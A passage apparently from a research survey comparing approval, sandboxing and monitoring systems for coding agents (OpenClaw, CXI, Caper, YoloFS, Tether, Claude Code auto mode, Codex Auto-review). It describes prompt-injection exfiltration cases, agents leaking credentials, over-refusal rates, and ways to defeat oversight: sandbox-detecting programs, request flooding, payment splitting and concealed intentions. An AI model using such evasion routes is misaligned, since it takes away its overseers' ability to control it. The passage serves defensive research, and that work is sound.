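Deleting one named file is an easy case because the tool's arguments specify nearly all of the effect. Shell commands are harder, and OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers and can control through chat programs such as Telegram, has unusually detailed rules for them.

According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals advanced*, an approval always applies to the exact arguments, working directory and environment. If the command runs a script directly, OpenClaw also tries to bind the approval to the script file by recording its contents. *Exec approvals* adds that OpenClaw won't run the command if the file changes between approval and execution. This check would catch the colleague's 10:05 update in the earlier example if the command ran a single script instead of a Makefile.

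Some commands run code from several files, or from a place that OpenClaw can't determine. If OpenClaw can't identify exactly one local file to tie an approval to, it won't run the command based on that approval. The documentation gives the example of package scripts, which are commands that a project defines under short names. Both `npm test` and `npm run db:push`, the command that erased the live records on Replit, run package scripts, so a reviewer who approves either one has seen only the script's name.

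OpenClaw's documentation describes file binding as "intentionally best-effort", not a complete account of what an interpreter (a program that runs scripts) may load. A bound script can load a second file that OpenClaw hasn't recorded. For commands it refuses, OpenClaw recommends a sandbox, a separate machine, or a list of programs that the user has decided to trust, whatever they do.

These refusals affect a lot of ordinary programming work, since running a project's tests is one of the most common things a coding agent does. They protect only users who have turned approvals on. As of April 2026, OpenClaw's default settings let the agent run commands on the user's machine without asking.

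### Code that nobody reviewed

The main objection to this view is that an approved command can still call code that nobody has reviewed. A gateway that ties approval to `make clean && make` will run exactly that command, even in a project whose Makefile deletes the source code.

Adding the Makefile to the digest, and then every file it calls, leads back to the view that every input should be fixed, and to the difficulty of listing those inputs.

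Supporters of binding can reply that agents should use the shell less. A reviewer can judge the description of a tool that deletes one named file or pays one named account. The more of an agent's work goes through such tools, the less its effects depend on things the reviewer can't see. ASU's card also marks commands that contain program code, so the user at least notices them. But coding agents need to build and test software, and a project's own build scripts can do almost anything.

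Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, gives a more complete answer, which is to bind the effect as far as possible and limit the rest. The system, CXI, is designed for agents that read text an attacker may have written, such as a bug report. Before anything runs, it creates a manifest, which records the action, the state of the project, the acting user and the policy version. Each important part of the action, including the choice of tool, the target and the effect, needs its own authorization. All these authorizations must refer to the same manifest, so that nobody can reuse one for a different action.

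CXI binds different things for different kinds of action. For a patch, it works out the actual change to the project, with the starting commit, the paths, and the old and new contents of each file. If somebody applies the same patch to a different commit, the authorization no longer matches. For a database query, it binds the parsed statement, its parameters, the structure of the database, and the data the statement may write.

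CXI can't work out in advance what a shell command will change. Instead, it binds the command's arguments, environment and working directory, which are written out by trusted code rather than the model. It also binds sandbox rules that set which files the command may write, which network connections it may open and which processes it may start. For `make clean && make`, these rules could allow writing only in `build/`. If the Makefile then tries to delete `src/`, the operating system stops it, even if nobody has read the Makefile.

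In a test with 400 tasks in software projects, Santos-Grueiro found no case in which CXI let an unauthorized action through. The agents completed 231 of the tasks safely. Of the other 169, CXI couldn't parse the model's output in 73, the proposed effect had no authorization in 61, and the agent carried out an authorized action that didn't accomplish the task in 35. An authorized action can still be harmful, because separate programs decide which effects are acceptable, and CXI will execute a harmful effect if one of them accepts it. CXI also doesn't control actions that reach a tool without going through it.

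With the sandbox, the reviewer approves anything the command might do within the limits, rather than one known effect. This works well when the limits enclose only things that are easy to replace, such as compiled output, but poorly for `make migrate`, the command that changed a database and also deleted three tables. A migration needs permission to alter the database's structure, and a limit loose enough for the intended change may also allow the deletions. If the agent submitted the database statements itself, CXI could bind them one by one. But here a program behind the Makefile produces them, and unless somebody can work out from its code which statements it will send, the only way to find out is to run it.

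## The view that effects should be reviewed after a trial run

A reviewer can't tell from the words `make migrate` that the migration will also delete three tables. Supporters of a trial run therefore let the command run first in a private copy of the project. The reviewer looks at what changed and decides whether to keep it. She can see what the Makefile and the compiled program behind it did without having to read them.

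If the reviewer keeps the changes from the trial run, the command never has to run again, so nobody needs to list its inputs or make it repeatable, which is the hard part of the approach of fixing every input.

### From `try` to agents

The idea is older than AI agents. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) cites security research from 2003 and 2006 in which untrusted programs ran in isolation and their effects were applied only if they passed a safety check.

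A small Linux tool called `try` lets shell users review a command's changes to files before applying them. PaSh (2023) published the code, and Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe the tool in *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try*. The user types `try` in front of a command. The command can read the user's real files, but whatever it writes goes into a separate folder. If it deletes a file, `try` hides that file from the command and leaves the real one alone. When the command finishes, `try` lists the added, changed and deleted files, and applies the changes to the real file system only if the user agrees.

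One of the paper's examples is a script that a language model wrote to clean up the script's own folder. The script would delete everything the user has permission to delete if it were started from certain places. With `try`, the user sees the home folder on the list of deletions and declines. In tests on five other scripts written by a language model, the files ended up the same as without `try`, and the scripts took 1.1 to 1.9 times as long. The tool is meant to catch everyday mistakes, and a program written to get around it might succeed.

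`try` also has a dry-run option, which shows the changes and always discards them. A user who approves of the changes must run the command again for real, and the second run may have different effects.

Horowitz and Heer (2026) borrow the technique in *ShellVis*, which is for people who are still writing a script. Each time the programmer saves the script, ShellVis runs it on a protected view of the files and shows what each line did. In their example, a script should sort photos into folders by year but lacks the line that creates the folders, so it would give every photo from the same year the same file name, and each would replace the one before. The programmer sees this and adds the line while the real photos are intact. All seven people who tried ShellVis found it helpful, though it protects only files.

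For agents, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEX*, argued that people often find it easier to check a result than to understand the code that produced it. They compared this to judging a cake by its taste instead of its recipe, but conceded that people might prefer to check the process for an audit report. Their system, GoEx, let many actions take effect immediately and relied on being able to undo them. A language model could write the reverse operation, but might get it wrong. For databases, GoEx could instead leave the changes uncommitted until the user accepted them. Patil and colleagues also suggested that online services should show what a request would change before carrying it out.

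### How Caper handles a command

Caper, the approval system that Wu and colleagues presented in October 2026, does a trial run of every shell command. The agent works inside a container that Caper controls. When the agent proposes a command, the following happens.

1. Caper takes a snapshot of the container.
2. It runs the command there, with a time limit and no network access. A tracing program records which processes start, which files they read and change, which connections they attempt and what they print. Caper holds back the output, so the agent doesn't see it yet.
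3. It condenses the record into an effects report of at most 8 KB. The report lists changed files and includes a diff for small text files. For each attempted connection and each piece of output, it names the files that the same process had read beforehand. It lists any reading of passwords or keys, without copying the secrets, and says how much it has left out.
4. A language model, the approver, receives the report along with the command, the user's request and the conversation so far. It answers "allow" or "block" and gives a reason. Its instructions tell it to ignore any orders it finds in files or output.
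5. If the approver allows the command, Caper deletes the snapshot, leaves the container as the command left it, and passes the output to the agent. If the approver blocks it, Caper discards the container, starts a new one from the snapshot, and tells the agent the reason.

For `make migrate`, the report showed that the database file had shrunk from 32 KB to 20 KB. The approver blocked the command because the smaller file suggested lost data and there was no backup. The agent then read the migration code, copied the database and ran only the migration script, which left the tables intact.

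In another test, the agent ran a project script that was supposed to check dependencies. The script changed no files, so a list of changed files would have been empty. But the effects report showed that it had read a file of credentials and tried to contact outside machines, and the approver blocked the script.

The delay is small. The trial adds about half a second to an allowed command and 1.5 seconds to a blocked one, and the approver typically needs about three seconds to decide. The cost of the language models roughly triples, from 0.6 to 1.9 cents per task.

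### Why the command needs to run only once

A command's effects can be written as *f*(*c*, *x*), where *c* is the command and *x* is everything else that determines the effects. A reviewer who reads the command knows *c* but little of *x*. A trial run uses the actual *x*, even if nobody has listed what it contains, and the reviewer judges the result.

Reproducibility matters when the reviewed run and the run that takes effect are different. In Caper they are the same, because a command has already run exactly once by the time it is allowed, and Caper keeps the effects of that run.

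A script may pack files into an archive in a different order each time it runs. If a reviewer inspects one archive and the script then builds another for release, nobody has inspected the archive that users receive. The team can avoid this by releasing the archive the reviewer inspected. Differences between runs then don't matter, whether they come from file order, timestamps, random identifiers or anything else that varies between untampered builds.

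A trial run can also handle commands that are hard to bind to an approval, such as `npm test`, which OpenClaw refuses to run even with approval. Caper can run the tests and report what changed.

This applies only to effects that stay inside the copy. Caper can discard a changed file but can't recall an email, so it switches off the network. Whether a system can hold back messages and payments in a similar way is a separate question. The database in the `make migrate` case was a file inside the container, but the live database on Replit was not part of the project's files, so a trial without network access would probably have shown only a failed connection.

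### Fewer harmful outcomes on SABER

To find out how much the effects report helps, Wu and colleagues used tasks from *SABER*, a benchmark by Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026). Each of its 716 tasks has a realistic software project and a reasonable request that an agent could carry out in a harmful way. In some tasks, an attacker has hidden instructions in the project's files. In others there is no attacker, but the agent may choose a risky method, such as resetting a whole database when a small change would do. In the rest, the project's notes or settings show that doing what the user asked would be dangerous. Fixed rules check the agent's commands and the state of the project for harm, and a language model looks for harm that the rules miss.

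When Hu and colleagues tested 13 models, the best, Claude Opus 4.6, caused harm in 54.7% of runs. They left out runs in which the agent made no progress, so this figure isn't comparable with those for Caper.

Wu and colleagues compared Caper with six other systems on the 682 tasks that need only a shell. Each system attempted each task once, and the agent's model was GLM-5.3-Flash, except in one extra test without approval. CARE applies fixed rules to the command's text and asks a language model about unclear cases. TS-Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard and Qwen3Guard are models that classify requests and actions as safe or unsafe. Claude Code's Auto Mode combines rules with a language model that reads the conversation. YoloFS lets commands run and shows the agent which files they changed.

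With Caper, 6.7% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% for the other six systems and 19.7% with no approval. The gap between Caper and the next best system is well outside the margin of error. The researchers had first corrected SABER's rules, which counted some harmless commands as harmful, such as a search for the name of a risky program. Under the original rules, Caper's rate was still the lowest, at 9.0% compared with 16.0% for the next best system.

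However, the share of tasks that the agent completed without harm fell from 57.4% with no approval to 48.6% with Caper. Justified refusals rose from 9.1% to 19.1%, which roughly offsets this drop. But the share of tasks in which the agent did no harm but failed or refused needlessly also rose, from about 14% to 25%. Much of the harm that Caper prevented was thus replaced by unfinished work, which is still preferable to losing a database.

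The choice of agent mattered more than the choice of approver. With no approval, an agent using the older model DeepSeek-V3.2 caused harm in 52.7% of the tasks.

Caper's advantage also depended on the kind of harm. With Caper, information leaked in 4.3% of the tasks designed to test for leaks, compared with at least 18.5% with each of the other six systems. Harm occurred in 14.3% of the tasks about destroying data, slightly more than with Auto Mode (13.0%). One likely reason is that you can often tell from a command's text that it deletes data, whereas a leak inside a script isn't visible in the command that runs it.

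### Dangerous tasks with harmless twins

An approver could do well on SABER by blocking anything that looks risky. To test whether approvers can tell a harmful command from a harmless one with the same text, Wu and colleagues built a second benchmark, YoloFS-Ext, from 13 small projects first used to test YoloFS.

In each dangerous task, the user asks for something routine, such as formatting the source code, and names the tool to use. The tool does the job but also deletes or overwrites a file the user didn't mention. The harmful code is in a script, a Makefile, a chain of scripts or a compiled program. Each of the 102 dangerous tasks has a twin with the same request, command and files, except that the tool does only what it should, so blocking the twin is always a mistake. The pairs work like the two projects with different Makefiles.

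| System | Harm on SABER | Harm in dangerous tasks | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| CARE | 15.0% | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| TS-Guard | 18.8% | 94.1% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 18.6% | 62.7% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3Guard | 16.0% | 67.6% | 0.0% |
| Claude Code Auto Mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 35.3% | – (never blocks) |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

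Caper blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and the harmless command in only one of the 102 twins. The systems that read text barely distinguished between the two. TS-Guard, for example, blocked the command in 8.8% of the dangerous tasks and in 8.8% of the twins.

The researchers designed these tasks so that the text would not reveal the danger, which meant that systems that read only text were bound to do badly. Tools that secretly destroy files are presumably rarer in ordinary work, so the SABER results are probably a better guide to Caper's everyday benefit. In the fairest comparison, Wu and colleagues replaced Claude Code's built-in approver with Caper and kept the same models for the agent and the approver. Harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9% in the dangerous tasks, but only from 14.8% to 10.0% on SABER.

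### Predicting the effects instead of observing them

A language model could instead read the project's code and predict what a command will do, which would make the trial run unnecessary. Wu and colleagues also tested this. Before each decision, a model read the command and the files it referred to, following references up to three levels deep, and the approver received the model's prediction instead of the effects report.

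| What the approver saw | Harm in dangerous tasks | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command only | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, with predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, with observed effects (Caper) | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predictions prevented harm at least as well as observation, though the difference between 3.9% and 7.8% is only four tasks, too few to show that prediction is safer. But the approver blocked 63 of the 102 harmless twins when given predictions, and only one when given observed effects. Wu and colleagues explain that a prediction leaves the approver uncertain. The predicting model couldn't read compiled programs, and the approver blocked every twin that used one. Even when the tool was a single readable script, it blocked almost half of the twins. An agent that is blocked from running the project's own tools more than half the time isn't much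 use, so its user would probably turn the approver off.

Harm also depends on what the report shows. Removing the diffs raised it from 7.8% to 13.7%. All of the increase came from overwritten files, because without a diff the report shows only that a file's size has changed.

The approver also has to recognise harmful effects when they are reported. With a weaker model as approver, the effects report cut the share of twins blocked from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. The weaker model had blocked many commands because it lacked information about their effects, and once it had the report, it let too many of them through.

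More context didn't always help. When the approver saw only the command and the observed effects, without the user's request or the conversation, harm was just 1.0% and it blocked no twins. Perhaps a request to clean up a project makes an extra deletion look intended. In other tasks the approver needs the request, since deleting a folder is right only if the user asked for it.

### YoloFS and the agent as its own reviewer

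Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Of the cases with a known outcome, 40% involved unrecoverable losses. Their system, YoloFS, stages all of an agent's file changes. After each command, the agent sees a list of what changed and can return to an earlier snapshot. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and accepts or discards them, and the agent can't accept its own changes. Because reading a secret can't be undone, YoloFS can also ask the user before a command opens certain files.

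Reviewing effects after a trial run means fewer interruptions. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code needed the user's help 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it.

Zhong and colleagues also tested YoloFS on 11 tasks with hidden harm. In eight of them, the agent detected the damage and reversed it. In the other three, it treated the damage as part of the task. One deployment script copied the source code and then deleted the original folder. The agent detected the deletion but treated it as normal. The changes were still staged, so the user could have discarded them.

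The tests by Wu and colleagues had no user. They rebuilt the part of YoloFS that the agent sees, left out the questions about sensitive files, and judged the staged files as they stood before any final review. The outcome then depended on whether the agent noticed the harm. Of the 102 dangerous tasks, three of the 66 in which the agent reversed at least one change ended in harm, compared with 33 of the 36 in which it reversed nothing. Caper shows a command's effects to a separate model, which decides, before the agent gets any output, whether to block the command, and gives a reason if it does. The agent safely completed 60.8% of the dangerous tasks with Caper, compared with 22.5% with YoloFS.

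On SABER, there was slightly more harm with YoloFS than with no approval. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the agent sending out credentials before it could react. However, the difference is within the margin of error, and the complete YoloFS might have asked the user before letting a command read some of those credentials.

These results are good evidence that an agent shouldn't be the only reviewer of its own commands. But nobody tested how well YoloFS protects a user who carefully checks the staged changes at the end.

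### Fixed rules in place of a language model

Caper's approver is a language model, so it can misread a report or judge the same report differently on another day. Tether, by Sistla and colleagues, builds on `try` but decides by fixed rules. It stages a command's file changes, holds its network requests, and works out where data may have gone. If a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether assumes that data from the first may be in the second.

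Suppose an agent may upload a status report but not the company's inventory. It uploads the report, copies the inventory into it, and then tries to upload it again with the same command. Tether allows the first upload but blocks the second because the report now contains confidential data. Since the rules are written in a formal language, the people who write them can prove properties such as that no permitted sequence of commands can read a protected file and then use the network.

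On two sets of coding tasks, Tether stopped every attack within its scope and wrongly stopped 2.3% and 5.0% of the harmless runs. The scope excludes databases and background programs whose actions Tether can't trace, as well as attacks that break no rule about files or data flow. A rule can forbid changes to a particular file, but it can't establish whether the current request is a good reason to change it. Somebody still has to compare the effects with what the user wanted, and in Caper the language model does this.

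### Keeping the result or running the command again

Wu and colleagues point out that an effects report describes only one run. A tool whose effects depend on the time, chance or its environment may behave differently the next time. An attacker could write a program that detects the sandbox and does no harm inside it, or one that waits before doing harm. Neither benchmark includes such an attack. How serious these limits are depends on whether the user keeps the trial's result or runs the command again elsewhere.

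| Limit | If the result is kept | If the command runs again elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Effects depend on time or chance | Harmless, because the reviewed outcome is the final one | The second run may do something nobody reviewed |
| Effects depend on the machine, its settings or its data | Matters only if the result has to work on another machine | Matters a great deal |
| The program behaves well in a sandbox | Harmless, unless it leaves behind code that runs later | The program may do its harm in the second run |
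| The trial has no network access | The command may fail or do only part of its work | The second run may contact machines that the trial couldn't reach |
| The approver misjudges the report | Matters | Matters |

When the result is kept, the main worry is code left behind to run later. Caper's approver has instructions to look for such code, and if a later command in the same container runs it, Caper examines that command too. This protection ends once the user copies the project to her own machine and works there without Caper. An attacker could also spread a harmful change over several commands that each look harmless. Caper checks only shell commands, so edits the agent makes with its file-editing tool go through without a trial.

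People often have good reason to run a command again, such as when a team tests a deployment on a spare server before repeating it on the one its customers use. The settings, data and network there are all different, so the trial predicts the second run only to the extent that the inputs match. Somebody has to find out which inputs matter and keep them the same, as in a hermetic build.

Sometimes the team can move the result of a trial run instead of repeating the command. If an agent has built a program in a container and a reviewer has checked it, the team can copy that program to the server rather than rebuild it there. This doesn't work with a busy database. By the time a reviewer has approved a migration on a copy, customers have placed new orders in the original, and replacing it with the copy would delete those orders. The migration has to run again on the original, which now includes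 data that wasn't in the trial.

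## The view that reviewers cannot carry the load, so the agent's reach should be limited

Fixed inputs, exact approvals and trial runs all depend on an attentive reviewer, who has to understand the Makefile, read the path on the card or notice that a database has shrunk. People who hold the fourth view expect reviewers' attention to run out. They would decide once which files and servers the agent can reach, let it work freely within those limits, and leave most of the remaining decisions to a program.

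### What a high approval rate means

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic attributes this to approval fatigue, in which people asked for approval again and again stop looking closely at what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%.

Neither figure proves that users are careless. Let *p* be the share of requests that are harmful, *m* the share of harmful requests that a reviewer misses, and *r* the share of harmless requests that she refuses. Then:

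**approval rate = (1 − p)(1 − r) + p·m**

A reviewer's approval rate mostly reflects how many requests are harmless. If one request in a hundred is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of requests, and one who never reads them approves 100%. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automated reviewer, whose sole purpose is to stop dangerous actions, approved 99.1% of the requests it received inside the company.

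Measuring *m* requires a request that the experimenter knows is harmful. For a coding study, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Of the testers, 13.6% refused it, while Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. People refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with approval fatigue.

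The testers had little to lose because they weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the result to justify a change to its product. Its evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automated approval. But a language model graded the harm, and the users who chose each mode may have differed in other ways.

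Code review shows a similar trend. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) follows 400 people through 11,429 reviews of changes proposed by AI agents. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on the code. The changes hadn't become smaller, and approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over that period. Some reviewers may have learned that the agents' work was good, but that wouldn't make it safe to stop checking.

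Frequent prompts also lead people to switch them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found a sizable minority of users who had given standing permission to every command beginning with `python`, which can run almost any program. Knowing about the danger doesn't seem to make people much more careful. In the survey of 203 developers by Wu and colleagues, those who had heard of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions without a close look more often than those who hadn't.

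### Limiting files and network

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox for the commands that Claude Code runs. A command can change files only in the project's folder and connect only to approved servers. The operating system applies these limits to every program the command starts, so they hold for a Makefile, a script or a compiled tool that nobody has read.

Anthropic argues that a sandbox needs to limit both network access and file access, because either limit can fail without the other. An agent with unrestricted network access could send out a private key it can read. An agent that can write anywhere could change files outside the sandbox and use them to get network access. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%.

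OpenAI's Codex has similar limits. Network access is off by default, and the `.git` folder is read-only even though it is inside the project. If the agent runs `make clean && make` in the project whose Makefile deletes both `src/` and `.git/`, the source code is deleted but Git's history survives. The user can restore the last version saved in Git, but loses any later edits. Rules like CXI's could also protect the source code by allowing writes only in `build/`, but somebody would have to know that the command doesn't need to write anywhere else.

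Limits also work when the reviewer has no reason to object. In an exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a task that included sending cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. A reviewer who compares the action with the user's request finds nothing wrong, because the user did request it. A sandbox that kept the credentials out of reach, or blocked the connection, would have prevented the leak. When Codex runs on OpenAI's servers, for instance, OpenAI removes the passwords and keys needed for setup before the agent starts work.

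### Classifiers for the rest

Even a sandboxed agent sometimes has to install a package or upload its work. Both companies now offer a language model that decides whether to allow such actions in the user's place.

Anthropic's version, auto mode, lets Claude Code read files and edit the project without a check, since the user can inspect those edits later. Shell commands and most other actions go to a classifier, unless one of the user's narrower standing permissions covers them. The classifier's fast first stage outputs only yes or no and leans towards blocking. A second stage reasons about whatever the first flagged before deciding.

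The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision, and removes tool output because it may contain an attacker's instructions. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier can check the script's contents. But it doesn't receive the contents of a Makefile that was already in the project, which helps explain why Wu and colleagues found that auto mode let through far more hidden harm than Caper.

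OpenAI's version, Auto-review, handles only requests to go beyond the sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the limits stay the same and only the reviewer changes. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from inside the company, of which 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and ran without review. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue in four of those cases and asked the user in three. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

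The companies have published these results on harmful actions:

| System | Test | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode | 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 17% |
| Auto mode | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Auto mode | The dangerous commands from the study of 1,053 testers | 11% |
| Auto mode | Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after Anthropic's improvements | 7% |
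| Auto-review | Synthetic actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 9.7% |

The only test on real misbehaviour gave the worst result, but it had only 52 cases, so the measured rate of 17% is compatible with a true rate of about 9% to 30%. Anthropic repeated the 17% figure in its later post on containment. Its newer results, from August 2026, come from different tests.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user's request to clean up a proposed change doesn't give the agent permission to overwrite the history of a shared branch. A stricter classifier would catch more. The first stage alone missed only 6.6% of the 52 actions, but it blocked 8.5% of ordinary harmless actions. Adding the second stage cut the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4%, and Anthropic accepted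 more misses in return.

Neither company presents its classifier as a guarantee. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands. Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Changing what the reviewer sees

Others reply that reviewers often fail because the request doesn't show them what they need to know. Kodathala and colleagues tested this with 15 language models from nine vendors acting as approvers. Each model judged 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones that looked slightly unusual. It saw each request once as a description written by the agent and once as a card generated from the actual tool call. Users sign a similar card in the researchers' digest-based approval system.

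In one case, the user asked the agent to email a report to their boss. The agent added a blind copy to an outside address and left this out of its description. All 15 models approved the email when shown the description but refused it when shown the card, which listed both recipients.

The models caught 30% of the harmful requests from the description and 98% from the card. Part of this gain was inevitable, since no reviewer can object to a recipient that the description leaves out. When the description included the clue, such as a web address that imitated a familiar one, the models caught 96% without the card. The experiment shows that language models use the missing information when they get it, but people may not.

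The models also refused 16% of the harmless requests when given the card, but none when given the description. Most of these refusals came from a flaw in the test, which used placeholders instead of real message texts. The models objected that the agent was about to send a placeholder. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2%.

No people took part in these experiments. In separate trials, programs played the human reviewer. The card still displayed the agent's explanation, in a box marked as untrusted. When the simulated reviewer believed the explanation, false explanations led to a harmful action in 54% of cases, no better than without the card. Removing the explanation cut this to 5%. Moving the confirmation to a phone made no measurable difference.

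A clear card also doesn't stop an agent from asking until the reviewer makes a mistake. If a reviewer independently misses each harmful request with probability *q*, the chance that at least one of *k* requests gets through is:

**1 − (1 − q)ᵏ**

A reviewer who misses one in five harmful requests has a 49% chance of approving at least one of three, and a 99% chance with 20. In Kodathala and colleagues' simulations, floods of requests always succeeded when the system set no limits. About half still succeeded under the limits in their system, which allows one pending request per session and locks the agent out after three refusals. None of the seven agent runtimes on which they could measure flooding limited the number of requests by default, and in five of them a single reply from the model produced 20 requests.

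In Anthropic's study of paid testers, most testers approved the dangerous command even though the prompt showed it. This limits how much one can expect from better displays, because a card can supply missing facts, but somebody who has stopped reading won't notice them.

### Steps that are harmless one by one

Sometimes even a complete description of the next action isn't enough for a reviewer to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name looks ordinary, so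 the action is forbidden only because of the earlier copying.

Payments can go wrong in the same way. In Kodathala and colleagues' simulations, an agent could always get around a limit on single payments by splitting a large payment into small ones. Splitting never worked once the system also limited the total over a period of time.

For files, Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records what each file is made from. If the agent writes a new file after reading several others, the new file inherits the origins of all of them:

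**origins(new file) ⊇ origins(input 1) ∪ … ∪ origins(input k)**

This is cautious, because the agent may not have copied anything from some of those inputs. Before an important action, the monitor compares the result with the user's original restrictions and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown". The monitor can either block the action or give evidence to a person. If it gives evidence, the approval screen quotes the user's restriction, shows the exact action, and describes the combined effect in one sentence, here that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows. The screen also links to the earlier steps that support this description. The reviewer then decides whether the action breaks the restriction.

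The researchers tested this screen and three simpler ones on 80 volunteers, 20 per screen. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's rules.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
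| The exact action, the user's restriction and a log of all steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

This is the best evidence from human participants that what a reviewer sees matters. Most of the improvement came from providing the facts, and it is less certain that organising them helps. After adjustment for differences between tasks and people, the new screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the plausible range is from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. For violations that depended on a chain of several steps, people approved seven of 30 unsafe requests with either screen.

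The volunteers also knew that their task was to judge requests, and half the requests were bad. A reviewer who sees one harmful request in a thousand may well read less carefully. Careful reading, at 33 seconds per request, would also take more than six and a half hours for the 720 requests in OpenAI's example, but less than two minutes for the three that reached the user. Detailed approval screens are therefore much more practical if something else first reduces the number of requests.

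When Hossain and colleagues let the monitor block actions by itself, the number of runs in which the agent did something forbidden fell from 52 of 120 to 6 with one model, and from 58 to 7 with another. Each model completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs. The monitor needs a record of every step to work this well. With only partial records, it detected 51 of the 80 combined violations, compared with 69 when it had full records, and because it also blocked unclear cases, the agents completed only 76.7% of the harmless runs.

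### Deciding what may cross the boundary

A sandbox limits how much damage an agent can do, but the agent can still do things inside it that the user didn't want. The 9,280 actions that ran without review in OpenAI's example could have included deleting a test that kept failing. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that a model hiding its intentions could take actions within the sandbox that Auto-review never checks.

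The limits can also be wrong. Anthropic's Cowork, an agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine with restricted network access. It needed access to Anthropic's own servers, and an outside researcher found that hidden instructions in a file could make it upload the user's documents to an attacker's account there. The sandbox allowed the upload, as designed, because the server was on the approved list. Anthropic concluded that approving a server means approving everything the agent can do through it, and now also checks that requests to its servers belong to the user's own session.

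Companies can have specialists set these limits. OpenAI's *running codex safely* describes a network policy for the company's own staff that allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Individual users may find this harder. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a study in which 113 people without a professional software background supervised a simulated agent through 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group approved each action, a second relied on a language model, and a third set rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

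The group with rules stopped a smaller share of the unwanted actions than either of the others, 20.1 percentage points less than the group approving each action and 14.5 points less than the language model. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and they then approved most of the unwanted actions when the agent asked. Their choice is understandable, because the agent had to spend money, send messages and delete things to do its job, and "never" would have blocked wanted actions too.

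Fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones cover the dangerous actions. Kodathala and colleagues simulated a reviewer who becomes more careless with every prompt. Attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when the system asked about everything, 62% when it asked about nothing, and 31% when it asked only about payment amounts and new payees. In that last case, most of the successful attacks used actions that the system no longer asked about. The exact numbers depend on how quickly the researchers assumed people would tire.

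The agent on Replit could erase live records because it had access to the live database. If it had been limited to a separate test database, nobody would have had to read `npm run db:push` correctly to prevent the loss. But a team that wants the agent to change the live database has to give it access, and then somebody must judge that change.

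## Whether all the inputs of a command can be recorded

Fixing every input works for builds because somebody has written a recipe that lists them, but a shell command has no such recipe. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave their agents a shell tool with three arguments: the command, a time limit and the working directory. Everything else that affects the result comes from the machine that runs the command. Replacing the shell with narrower tools would avoid much of the problem, but Fan and colleagues found that models skilled with the shell work well with it as their only tool for handling files, and cost less to run that way.

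### What the text leaves open

Suppose an agent proposes `pip install -r requirements.txt && pytest`. The first part installs the Python packages listed in `requirements.txt`, and the second runs the project's tests.

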